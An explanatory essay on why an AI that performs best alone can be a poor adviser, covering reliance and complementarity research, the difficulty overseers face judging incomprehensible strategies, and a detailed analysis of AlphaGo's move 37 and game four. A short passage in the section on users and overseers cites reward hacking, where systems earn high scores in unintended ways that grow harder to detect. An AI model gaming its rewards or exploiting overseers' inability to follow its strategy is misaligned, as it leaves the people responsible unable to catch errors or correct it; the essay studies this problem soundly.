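# Why the AI that performs best alone can be a poor adviser, and what AlphaGo's move 37 shows about it

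## Performing well alone and advising well

We can judge an AI system that gives advice by how well it would do the task alone or by how well people do the task with its help. These measures often agree, because a system that is usually wrong rarely helps anyone. But they can also rank systems in opposite orders, and driving directions are a familiar example.

A tourist who asks the way to a landmark may do better with the route that has the fewest turns than with the fastest one, as Sacharidis and Bouros (2013) point out in *Routing Directions*. In their example of a city with a ring road, the fastest route has a length of 10 and four turns, while the simplest route follows the ring and has a length of 40 and one turn. Suppose the lengths are in minutes, the tourist takes each turn correctly 80% of the time, and getting lost adds two hours. She then completes the four-turn route without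 a mistake only about 41% of the time, and her expected journey is 81 minutes, compared with 64 by the ring road. A resident who knows every shortcut and recommends the fastest route therefore gives her worse advice than one who knows only the ring road. For a driver who gets 95% of turns right, the fastest route is better, with an expected journey of 32 minutes compared with 46 by the ring road.

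Navigation apps make some allowance for this. When Waze introduced a setting that steers drivers around difficult intersections, Fortune (2016) reported that the company was trying to balance ease of driving with a short, efficient route.

### The terms

*Autonomous performance* is how well a system does a task when its outputs take effect without human judgment in between. Developers usually aim for it, even when nobody intends the system to act alone. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) argues that the most accurate model may not be the best partner, and notes that many systems in criminal justice, finance and healthcare only advise. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes the same habit in operations research, where most methods for computing recommendations assume that the decision maker will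 follow every recommendation.

*Decision support* is the use of a system to inform a person who makes the final decision. Psychologists studied the same arrangement between people as the judge-advisor framework, in which an advisor gives an opinion and a judge decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that researchers later put AI in the advisor's place.

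*Team performance* is the quality of the decisions that the person and the system reach together. It can be higher than the person's own performance but lower than the system's. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 70% of cases, a program in 90%, and the doctor with the program in 85%. The program has helped the doctor, but patients would have done better if the doctor had always followed it.

*Complementarity* is the stricter condition that the two together do better than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) proposed it as the proper goal for explanations of AI advice. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it through measured error on a set of cases. Write L for that error; complementarity then holds when

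L(team) < min( L(person), L(AI) ).

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work not to expect complementarity merely because a person and a model work together. It needs a concrete source, such as information that one of them has and the other lacks.

*Appropriate reliance* means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. There are four possible outcomes, for which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) supplies names:

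| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | correct adherence | detrimental override (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong | detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | corrective override |

Researchers disagree about how to count the cases in which a person relies on a machine's advice. The traditional method, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, uses only the final decision, so a person gets credit for relying on correct advice even if they would have given the right answer without it. In a newer method, researchers record the person's own answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases in which the two differ.

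Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the deeper objection that nobody can apply the definition until the outcome is known. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible, but the definition counts it as over-reliance on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following whichever party is more likely to be right given what the person knows at the time. That is clearly better guidance for someone making a decision. The outcome-based definition is still easier for an experimenter who knows the answers, provided nobody mistakes it for a measure of team performance. For example, Fok and Weld imagine two people, accurate 80% and 50% of the time, who both get advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and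 who can both tell perfectly when it is right. They rely on the AI equally well, but the first person's final accuracy is 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second's is 55%.

### How good advice fails

Advice can be useless to the person who receives it even if the system would get an excellent result by carrying out the whole plan itself.

A person may reject good advice because it looks wrong. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, note that in long strategic problems a decisive action may pay off only much later and may make things look worse in the meantime. One of their examples of a machine's surprising strategy is move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo could play the move without anyone's consent, but if an adviser proposed such a move to a human player, the player would have to accept it first.

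Overriding a machine can be sensible, though. The reasons Grand-Clément and Pauphilet list include that people sometimes know more than the machine. For example, a warehouse worker can see that an item folds and will fit in a smaller box than the program recommends. People may also weigh the goals differently, or generally prefer human judgment to an algorithm's. Rejecting strange-looking advice often works, but it fails when the machine is better for reasons the person cannot see.

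A person who cannot tell good advice from bad may instead accept both. If the system is much the better of the two, the results will be good on average, but the person adds nothing to them. Some simple algebra shows why. Let the system be right in a share *a* of cases and the person in a share *h*, and let the person follow the advice in a share *q* of cases, picked at random. The team is then right in a share

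*qa* + (1 − *q*)*h*

of cases. This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the larger of *a* and *h*. With *a* = 0.9, *h* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8 it comes to 0.86, which is worse than the system alone. To beat both, the person has to be more inclined to follow the advice in the cases where it is the better bet. Fok and Weld draw a blunt conclusion for systems that outperform people: if an explanation only induces blind trust, it is naive to think that the person is overseeing anything, and one may as well ask whether the system should run by itself.

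Advice can also fail after a person accepts it, because they cannot carry out the steps that must follow. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common experience in chess. Players take moves from engines, the programs that play the game and rate its positions, and then find that they cannot follow them up. An engine's rating assumes strong play afterwards, so its top move may be best only for someone who can also find the moves that follow. The paper calls a strong system *skill-compatible* if a much weaker player could take over from it at any point and still do well. Measures of appropriate reliance miss this kind of failure because they score each decision separately, and the player did follow correct advice when choosing the move.

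It matters which of these has gone wrong, because fixing one can make another worse. Presenting advice more persuasively may help a person accept good advice that looks odd, but it will also make a person who can't tell good advice from bad more likely to accept bad advice. It won't help the chess player who is lost two moves later, because that player needed a different move.

### What "incomprehensible" can mean

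"The machine is incomprehensible" is too vague an explanation for all of this, because "incomprehensible" covers at least four conditions, and a person can be in one of them without being in the others.

Sometimes people do not notice what the machine responds to. A program that reads medical scans might detect a pattern that no radiologist has thought to look for. Software that highlights the most influential parts of the image can help people see such a pattern, and occasionally it exposes a mistake. Fok and Weld mention a program that justifies a lung cancer diagnosis by highlighting an artifact outside the lung.

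In Go and chess this is less often the problem, since every stone and piece is in plain view. Instead, the human player doesn't understand why the action is good. A *comprehensible strategy* is one whose merits the relevant person can see before the outcome is known, well enough to judge the strategy or continue it. A strange move looks wise to everyone once it has won the game, but by then it is too late to help the player who had to decide on it. Andrulis and colleagues argue that work on explaining AI tends to skip this problem by assuming an expert who already understands the strategic situation and can easily judge the right action. That assumption fails when the machine's strategy is better than the expert's.

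Explaining an action in words is a further skill. A strong player may see at once that a move is good and be unable to say why. Some good moves may have no short explanation. Hamade and colleagues base this on experience in chess and on complexity theory. Researchers believe that evaluating game trees in general lies outside NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about inventive AI, notes that models can now justify their actions in English. That should make it easier to learn from them, but a fluent justification may not help the listener judge the action, and it may not describe how the model chose that action.

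An AI that performs well alone can also be a poor adviser because people cannot check its answers. *Verification*, establishing that an answer is correct, sometimes requires no understanding of how the answer was found. In Fok and Weld's example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze and highlights the path. A person can trace the path without knowing anything about the program's search. Without the path, the person must either solve the maze or take the answer on faith. With small changes to the task, a highlighted path is no longer enough. A path that runs into a wall does not prove that no other path exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the person must compare the paths to all three. Strategic advice is usually harder to check than either of these answers, because whether it was right depends on what an opponent does next or on other events that have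 not happened yet.

A person who could check every answer would accept good advice and reject bad advice. But a player who has to continue alone from the resulting position also needs to understand why the move is good.

### Users and overseers

A user wants a good decision. An *overseer*, the person or system responsible for judging an AI's actions and correcting or stopping them, must also catch the AI's errors and notice if it is pursuing an aim that nobody wanted it to have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places users and overseers in separate layers and illustrates them with a program that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the scan with the program's help is a user. The senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for a decline in the program's accuracy are overseers.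 One person can hold both roles, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things an overseer needs: the power to change what the system does or brings about, enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when ("epistemic access"), control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer who cannot follow the system's strategy lacks the necessary knowledge, even if the other three conditions hold, and a stop button is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, who then end up overseeing them.

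The gap between what the machine can do and what people can follow is therefore a problem for both users and overseers, but the consequences differ. A user who cannot see the merits of a strange action may miss a better decision, but can reasonably follow the program if it has been right far more often than the user has. An overseer cannot rely on that record as much, because approving every action on the basis of past success is no longer oversight. Yet an overseer who cannot judge strange actions cannot tell the excellent ones from the harmful ones.

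*MONA* (2025), a paper on a method for training AI, makes this point about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend. Developers can patch such behaviour as long as they can detect it, but detection will become much harder as systems learn strategies that humans do not understand. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, considers an overseer that is more intelligent than the agent it rewards. The rewards encourage the agent's best effort only if they track the real value of its actions, which is difficult to achieve even with the overseer's greater intelligence.

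Overseers face the same difficulty as the chess player who must continue from a position that someone stronger created. Gaube and colleagues list handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as one way that oversight reduces harm. The person who takes over inherits the situation the system has created. If the system's strategy relied on later steps that only it could find, stopping it halfway may leave the person worse off than if a weaker system had been in charge from the start.

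## What happened with AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away. Move 37 of the second game became the most famous of the match, partly because the experts watching could not tell whether it was brilliant or a blunder.

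### The move and its reception

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The main aim is to surround empty space. According to lecture slides from the University of Alberta (2016), the winner is whoever controls more than half the board, after White receives points to offset Black's advantage in moving first. In Seoul, White received 7.5 points.

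Players number the lines of the board from the edge inwards. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The opponent can usually push along underneath and collect territory, while the attacker gets a wall of stones that may be useful in the centre later. Each push secures two points below it if the enemy stone is on the third line, which professionals considered a fair exchange for the wall, and three points if it is on the fourth, which seemed too much. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

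AlphaGo, playing Black, made move 37 on the fifth line, against a stone that Lee had just played on the fourth line on the right side. The natural reply was to push down the fourth line and take the territory. Lee played on the upper side of the black stone instead, because he felt he had to defend the area above it, according to the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. AlphaGo took the lower point itself at move 63, and by the end of the game Lee was defending that part of the side from the second line.

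Silver recalls that players thought Aja Huang, the DeepMind team member placing AlphaGo's stones, might have made a mistake. Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank of 9-dan and was commentating in English, put the stone on his display board and then moved it because it seemed so obviously wrong. He later called the move creative and unique. Another professional, An Younggil, called it "rare and intriguing" and Lee's reply "exquisite". In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the day of the game, one poster gave a second-hand report that a move, possibly this one, had made the champion Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh.

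Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo in October 2015. He thought move 37 was odd at first but soon found it beautiful, and said "It's not a human move." His admiration doesn't show that he could judge how much the move was worth or play on from it.

Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to move 37, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a short account by a computer scientist who teaches AlphaGo's methods at Cornell. That was about a tenth of the two hours he had for the game before overtime. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

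AlphaGo's own developers were no better able to judge the move. In *AI Finds A Way*, Marc Lanctot recalls watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office while Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and AlphaGo's technology well, narrated the game. When the move appeared, Baker stopped talking for a moment, then tried to work out why the program had chosen it. The group spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan. They knew how the program worked and could see every stone, but they still couldn't tell whether the move was good.

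Lee resigned after move 211. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said afterwards that AlphaGo's estimates had pointed to a win from about the middle of the game. The American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead at that point.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A program could in principle play Go perfectly by listing every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. Dean estimates that this tree would contain roughly 10^360 positions, based on around 250 choices at each of about 150 moves. AlphaGo therefore had to look at only a few of the possible moves and judge positions long before the game was over. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the version that beat Fan Hui did this. The version that played Lee had better networks but the same general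 design.

To narrow down the moves, DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. This *policy network* takes any position and gives each legal move a probability. When DeepMind tested it on games not used in training, the move it rated most probable was the human's move 57% of the time.

DeepMind then had a copy of this network play over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it after each batch to make it more likely to play the moves from won games. This self-play network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

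To judge positions, DeepMind trained a *value network* to predict who would win. It learned from 30 million further games that the program played against itself, using one position from each. The researchers had first tried using whole games between humans, but successive positions in a game are almost identical, and the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, both errors were about 0.23. Because the value network learned from the results of self-play, human conventions against certain kinds of move had no direct effect on its ratings.

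AlphaGo uses these networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many lines of play from the current position. In each simulation, the program follows moves it has already examined until it reaches a position at the edge of what it has explored. It rates that position with the value network and also by the result of quickly playing out the game with a cruder policy. It then averages the two ratings and uses the result to update the running average for every move along the line. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so an average of 0.10 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning.

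At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo picks the move *a* in position *s* that has the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a),

where

u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the move's average result so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, P is its probability according to the policy network, and c is a constant, set to 5 in the match against Fan Hui. The term u is a bonus for exploring, which is large for moves a human would be likely to play and shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often rather than the one with the highest average, because a high average can come from a few lucky results.

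An invented example shows how a move with a human probability of 1 in 10,000 can win this contest. Suppose only two moves matter. The familiar one has P = 0.4 and leads to a 55% chance of winning, so its Q is 0.10. The strange one has P = 0.0001 and leads to a 60% chance, so its Q would be 0.20, but the search gives it a Q of 0 until the move has been tried.

| Simulations so far | Familiar move, Q + u | Strange move, Q + u | Next simulation goes to |
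| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.10 + 0.198 = 0.298 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 | familiar move |
| 10,000 | 0.10 + 0.020 = 0.120 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 | familiar move |
| 48,000 | 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109 | 0 + 0.110 = 0.110 | strange move |
| 48,001 | 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109 | 0.20 + 0.055 = 0.255 | strange move |

The search doesn't try the strange move in the first 48,000 simulations. After one try, the move's average is so much better that every later simulation goes to it, and after a total of about 96,000 simulations it has the most visits. DeepMind gave AlphaGo's speed as 60,000 positions a second, so this would take a couple of seconds. The low probability that a human would play the move delays the first try but doesn't count against the move after that.

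A real search is noisier than this, because half of each rating comes from a single quick playout that either wins or loses. If the first playout after the strange move was a loss, the move's average would start at −0.4, and by the same formula the search would not try it again for about four million simulations, or more than a minute. (AlphaGo also rescaled the policy network's probabilities and ran many simulations in parallel, which I leave out of the arithmetic.) So the program could find moves that people hardly ever play, but it could also miss them.

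After the match, Google wrote that, on its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. Dean explains that this figure came from the same policy network, as its prediction of what a strong human player would do. Nobody had counted how often professionals play such moves, and most players on the server were weaker than Lee. The figure also doesn't measure how good the move was. A player choosing at random among 250 legal moves would be 40 times as likely to play it, and most moves that strong players almost never make are bad.

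AlphaGo's design also contains a small case of the report's main problem. The policy network is a kind of adviser because it suggests moves to the search. The self-play network was a much better player on its own, yet Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with suggestions from the network that imitated humans. They presume this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training favours a single best one.

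In the second case, a larger network averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It beat the standard policy network in 69% of games when both played without search. But when each supplied suggestions to the full program, the version with the larger network won only 5% of games. The larger network took 55 milliseconds per evaluation, compared with 5 for the standard network, so the search could presumably evaluate far fewer positions. In both cases an algorithm received the advice, so human stubbornness or confusion cannot explain why the stronger player was less helpful.

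### Later analysis of the move

In the popular account, move 37 won the game. Silver says in his interview that the move made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning, and that the move is now part of Go knowledge. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, credits this "single creative play" with demonstrating the potential of AI. Many people now use "move 37" as shorthand for any highly effective AI idea that no human would have considered.

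This was hard to check in 2016. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, while AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly gave it a steady advantage late in the game. The post asks who other than AlphaGo could settle the disagreement.

Today KataGo, a free and open-source engine, is far stronger than any human player. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, began a three-game match against it with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

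Analysis with modern engines suggests that move 37 was one of several good moves available, which doesn't support its legendary reputation. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves. KataGo's main developer, himself a strong amateur, later added that modern engines' evaluation of the game hardly changes at move 37 or over the next few moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good.

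The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which is 2,500 times the figure from AlphaGo's policy network. AlphaGo's network learned to imitate people, while KataGo's learned from self-play. AlphaGo needed search to overcome its network's bias toward human moves, but the move is among the first KataGo considers. AlphaGo's famous figure therefore measures how far the move was from human habits in 2016, and is a poor measure of how hard the move is to find.

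The move may have hurt Lee even if it did not change the evaluation. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* calls it a blow in human terms, and notes that Lee had to play the last quarter of the game in one-minute overtime periods and seemed to stumble for lack of time. His long think at move 37 contributed to the time shortage. Shin described something similar after losing the first game of his 2026 match. KataGo's third move, which he had not expected at all, made his preparation useless, and he said it completely upset his state of mind. An opponent can benefit from causing this kind of surprise, but an adviser harms its own user if its suggestions have the same effect.

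KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could have usefully explained the move in words to a professional at the time. The move involves no sharp tactics, and a strong player can see the likely follow-ups fairly easily. It is harder to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition that this exchange could be good in this kind of position. If they have it now, the developer thinks they got it mostly through practice with engines, not through reasoning they could state. An explanation that satisfied people's curiosity might still have left them unable to recognise the next such position.

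The reassessment weakens move 37 as an example of people losing out by rejecting a machine's idea. If other moves were about as good, a player who chose a conventional one instead would have lost very little. The conventional move might even have been better for a human, since engine evaluations assume very strong play afterwards. Move 37 is stronger evidence that experts can misjudge a sound move, because some of the best players in the world thought it was a mistake.

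### Game four

AlphaGo won the third game as well, which decided the match. In the fourth, commentators had begun to think Lee was losing again when he played move 78, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Gu Li called it a "divine move" and said he had not expected it. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

AlphaGo replied badly. At move 79 it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, but by move 87 that estimate had fallen sharply. AlphaGo made a series of very poor moves up to move 101. Lee was ahead by move 92, and AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

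AlphaGo's search method may explain how this happened. AlphaGo uses the same rule to select its opponent's moves as its own. If the policy network gives a reply a very low probability, the search may hardly examine it and so overrate positions where that reply is strong. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for a Go website, suspected a weakness of this kind at the time, though he had no access to AlphaGo's calculations.

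According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the next day's activities so that the DeepMind team could search for bugs, but they found none. The program had worked as designed and still misjudged the position.

Even the quality of Lee's move is open to dispute. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, a running account of the match, quotes Redmond calling it "really brilliant" and crediting it with the win. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, players argued about whether the move was sound or worked only because AlphaGo answered it badly. One thought the distinction mattered little, because players generally win at Go through their opponents' mistakes.

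### Telling brilliance from error

*Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, a news report from the day of the fourth game, describes how commentators wondered during play whether AlphaGo's baffling moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work. Their hesitation was reasonable because AlphaGo had won all eight of its previous formal games against professionals, and some of its moves in those games had looked just as strange.

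At move 167 of the second game, AlphaGo played what commentators took for a blatant mistake that gave Lee a chance to come back. But AlphaGo chooses moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. An Younggil suggested that slack-looking moves like this one might be declarations of victory. So when a professional saw AlphaGo give away points, the program might have blundered or might have been comfortably ahead.

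AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning would have helped an observer who could see it, but the warning would have come late. The estimate was low during the run of bad moves from 87 to 101, but it was still 70% at move 79, when a warning would have been most useful. Hassabis said that the program made its mistake at move 79 and that its estimate did not reflect this until move 87. A program's confidence comes from the same networks and search as its moves, so when these misjudge a position, the confidence is likely to be wrong too.

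The result of the game is not a reliable guide to whether a move was good either. AlphaGo won the fifth game after making what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early on.

A professional who can't tell whether a strange-looking move is good can only go by the program's record. Suppose that nine in ten of AlphaGo's strange-looking moves are good, and that the good and bad ones look equally strange to the professional. The professional should then give every such move a 90% chance of being good, including both move 37 and move 79. That may be enough for a user, but it doesn't help an overseer find the bad moves.

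A second strong engine would have helped, because it might have made different mistakes, but there was none in March 2016. Silver and colleagues report that single-machine AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against the other leading programs, so an observer who checked a move with one of those programs would have been relying on a much weaker player.

### Playing and advising

AlphaGo did not need anyone to approve its moves. The match is therefore evidence of how AlphaGo performs alone and how experts react when they watch it, but not of what would have happened if a human had been playing Black with AlphaGo's advice.

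The value of move 37 depended on the next 50 to 100 moves, so a player who accepted it as advice would have had the same trouble as chess players who cannot follow up an engine's suggestion. If the player had received advice on that move alone, they might have done worse than if they had played an ordinary move.

A human player might not have reached a position where the move made sense. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post written on the day of the game, points out that AlphaGo had already broken with professional custom at moves 13 and 15. Move 15 was an exchange that professionals usually save for much later. AlphaGo added a stone nearby at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 then made these stones work together, with ten points of territory there by the end. Move 37 was good partly because it fitted so well with a plan the program had been following for more than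 20 moves.

An overseer with the power to veto moves could have replaced move 37 with a conventional move and barely weakened AlphaGo's position, according to KataGo's evaluation, whereas allowing move 79 helped to lose the fourth game. Vetoing whatever looked wrong would have worked well on these two moves. But AlphaGo won the match because it judged positions better than a top professional, and an overseer who vetoed this way throughout would have replaced much of that judgment with their own. To measure how much this would weaken AlphaGo's play, researchers would have to collect all the moves that professionals objected to during play, including those from games AlphaGo lost, and have a stronger engine rate each one. Move 37 isn't representative of those moves, because people remember it for being strange and for coming from a game AlphaGo won.

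## Theory: when the most accurate model is not the best adviser

Nobody has measured how well a professional would play with AlphaGo's advice, but simple arithmetic shows that a less accurate program can be the better adviser.

Suppose a person working alone gets 75 of 100 cases right, where each case has more than two possible answers. Model A gets 90 right, and nothing distinguishes its ten errors from its correct answers. Model B gets 88 right, made up of all 80 cases of a kind the person can recognise and 8 of the other 20. If the person always accepts A's advice, they get 90 right. If they accept B's advice on the 80 recognisable cases and decide the other 20 alone, at their usual 75% accuracy, they get 80 + 15 = 95.

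This assumes that the person is right in 75% of the 20 cases where B does badly, the same rate as in the other cases. If those cases are hard for people too and the person gets only 9 of them right, the total is 89 and A is the better adviser. B's advantage therefore depends on the person doing well in those 20 cases.

Neither model can help a person who rejects the adviser's answer whenever it differs from their own. They always give the answer they would have given without advice, so they score 75 with A, with B, and with an adviser that is never wrong. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) notes that advice can improve a person's judgment only when it contradicts that judgment.

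### Training a model for the team

Bansal and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. In their model, a program recommends an answer and states its confidence. The person either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision adds one point, a mistake subtracts *m* points, and solving the case subtracts *k* points for the time and effort.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
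| --- | --- | --- |
| Person accepts | 1 | −*m* |
| Person solves | 1 − *k* | −*m* − *k* |

Let *h* be the person's accuracy when solving alone and *p* the program's confidence, which the person takes at face value. Accepting is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*m* on average, and solving is worth *h* − (1 − *h*)*m* − *k*. A rational person accepts when

*p* ≥ *h* − *k* / (1 + *m*).

For example, suppose a person never makes mistakes but loses half a point for solving a case. If the penalty for a mistake, *m*, is one point, they should accept any recommendation with at least 75% confidence. If the penalty is five points, the threshold rises to about 92%.

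The team's expected score on a case is

(1 + *m*) × *p*(correct answer) − *m* if the person accepts, and

(1 + *m*) × *h* − *m* − *k* if the person solves,

where *p*(correct answer) is the probability that the program gave to the right answer. The second expression doesn't contain the program's prediction at all. Ordinary training rewards a program for better predictions on every case, but the team gains nothing from a slightly better prediction on a case that the person will solve anyway. A program trained on the team's score can sacrifice accuracy on those cases in order to be right, and confident, on more of the others.

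The same deductions apply to models A and B. With A the person scores 90 − 10*m*. With B they score 95 − 5*m* − 20*k*, where 20*k* is the deduction for the 20 cases they have to solve. B is the better adviser only if *k* is less than (1 + *m*)/4, which is half a point when *m* is 1.

Bansal and colleagues tested their method on two synthetic datasets and four real ones: German credit applications, credit-risk data from the company FICO, criminal reoffending, and deaths in hospital. They trained simple linear models and small neural networks, once with a standard accuracy objective and once to maximize the team's expected score. The tests involved no human participants. Instead, the formula assumed a person who is always right but loses half a point for solving a case, with *m* set to 1.

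Training the linear models on the team's score raised the expected score by 0 to 0.10 points per case. On the hospital data, the score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the model's own accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With neural networks, the same training raised the expected score by up to 0.08 points but lowered it by 0.027 on the German credit data.

On the FICO and reoffending data, the linear models trained for accuracy gave the team scores of 0.487 and 0.485, although the person could have earned 0.5 by solving every case alone. Training on the team's score brought both back to 0.5. On FICO, the best model the method found for this person was uncertain about every case, so the person would always ignore it, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 48%. The gain on FICO was much larger with a weaker person, at 0.133 instead of 0.013 when the person was right 80% of the time.

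The expected score gives a program credit for the probability it put on the right answer. The researchers also added up the points the team would actually have earned on the test cases. By this count, both the linear and the neural models trained for the team did worse than those trained for accuracy on all four real datasets, by about 0.02 to 0.08 points per case.

Part of the difficulty is that the team's score is flat wherever the person solves the case, so the training algorithm gets no signal there about how to improve the model. But the mismatch persisted when the researchers reduced each real dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. When they searched for the model that maximized the points actually earned, the score improved on only two of the four real datasets, by less than 0.01 points each. The evidence is therefore stronger for the argument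 that accuracy is the wrong target than for this method of replacing it.

Bansal and colleagues also note that real people may combine a recommendation with their own reasoning, and that people's accuracy varies from case to case. They warn that accepting every confident recommendation can be dangerous in practice, because a program may be confident but wrong in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

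### When the team beats both of its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for complementarity. Assume that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer becomes the final decision. Then only their disagreements matter:

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where the team rightly keeps the person's answer − share where it wrongly keeps it

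team's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases where the team rightly adopts the AI's answer − share where it wrongly adopts it

Complementarity holds when both differences are positive. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first line needs checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

The researchers applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five of the studies), and then decided again. In three studies, clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. In one of these four, a study of knee scans, they were right to keep their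 answer in 202 cases and wrong in 238.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts for the knee scans don't fit that explanation well. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, so they overruled the AI often, but in the wrong cases.

Choosing the right cases requires knowing something about the AI's errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a perfectly rational person needs to assume about an AI of unknown quality. The person and the AI each have a noisy reading of some quantity, such as the effect of an untested drug. The person can compare the two readings as often as they like, but doesn't know how closely the AI's readings follow the truth. They want a rule that uses the AI and can't do worse, on average, than ignoring it. When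 errors count by their square, such a rule exists only if

*g* < *d* × (share of the variance in the person's readings that is noise).

Here *d* is the lowest covariance between the AI's readings and the truth that the person thinks possible, and *g* is the highest covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. If the errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, the person can safely use any AI that is certain to provide at least a minimum amount of information. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, before the person can safely use it.

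Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that both tended to err in the same direction. Prompts that, for example, asked a model to focus on factors others might have missed weakened this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

### Evidence the person already has

People and machines are likely to make the same mistakes when they work from the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines *overlap* as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The AI's value as an adviser depends on the evidence the person lacks, so it can differ greatly from the AI's value when working alone.

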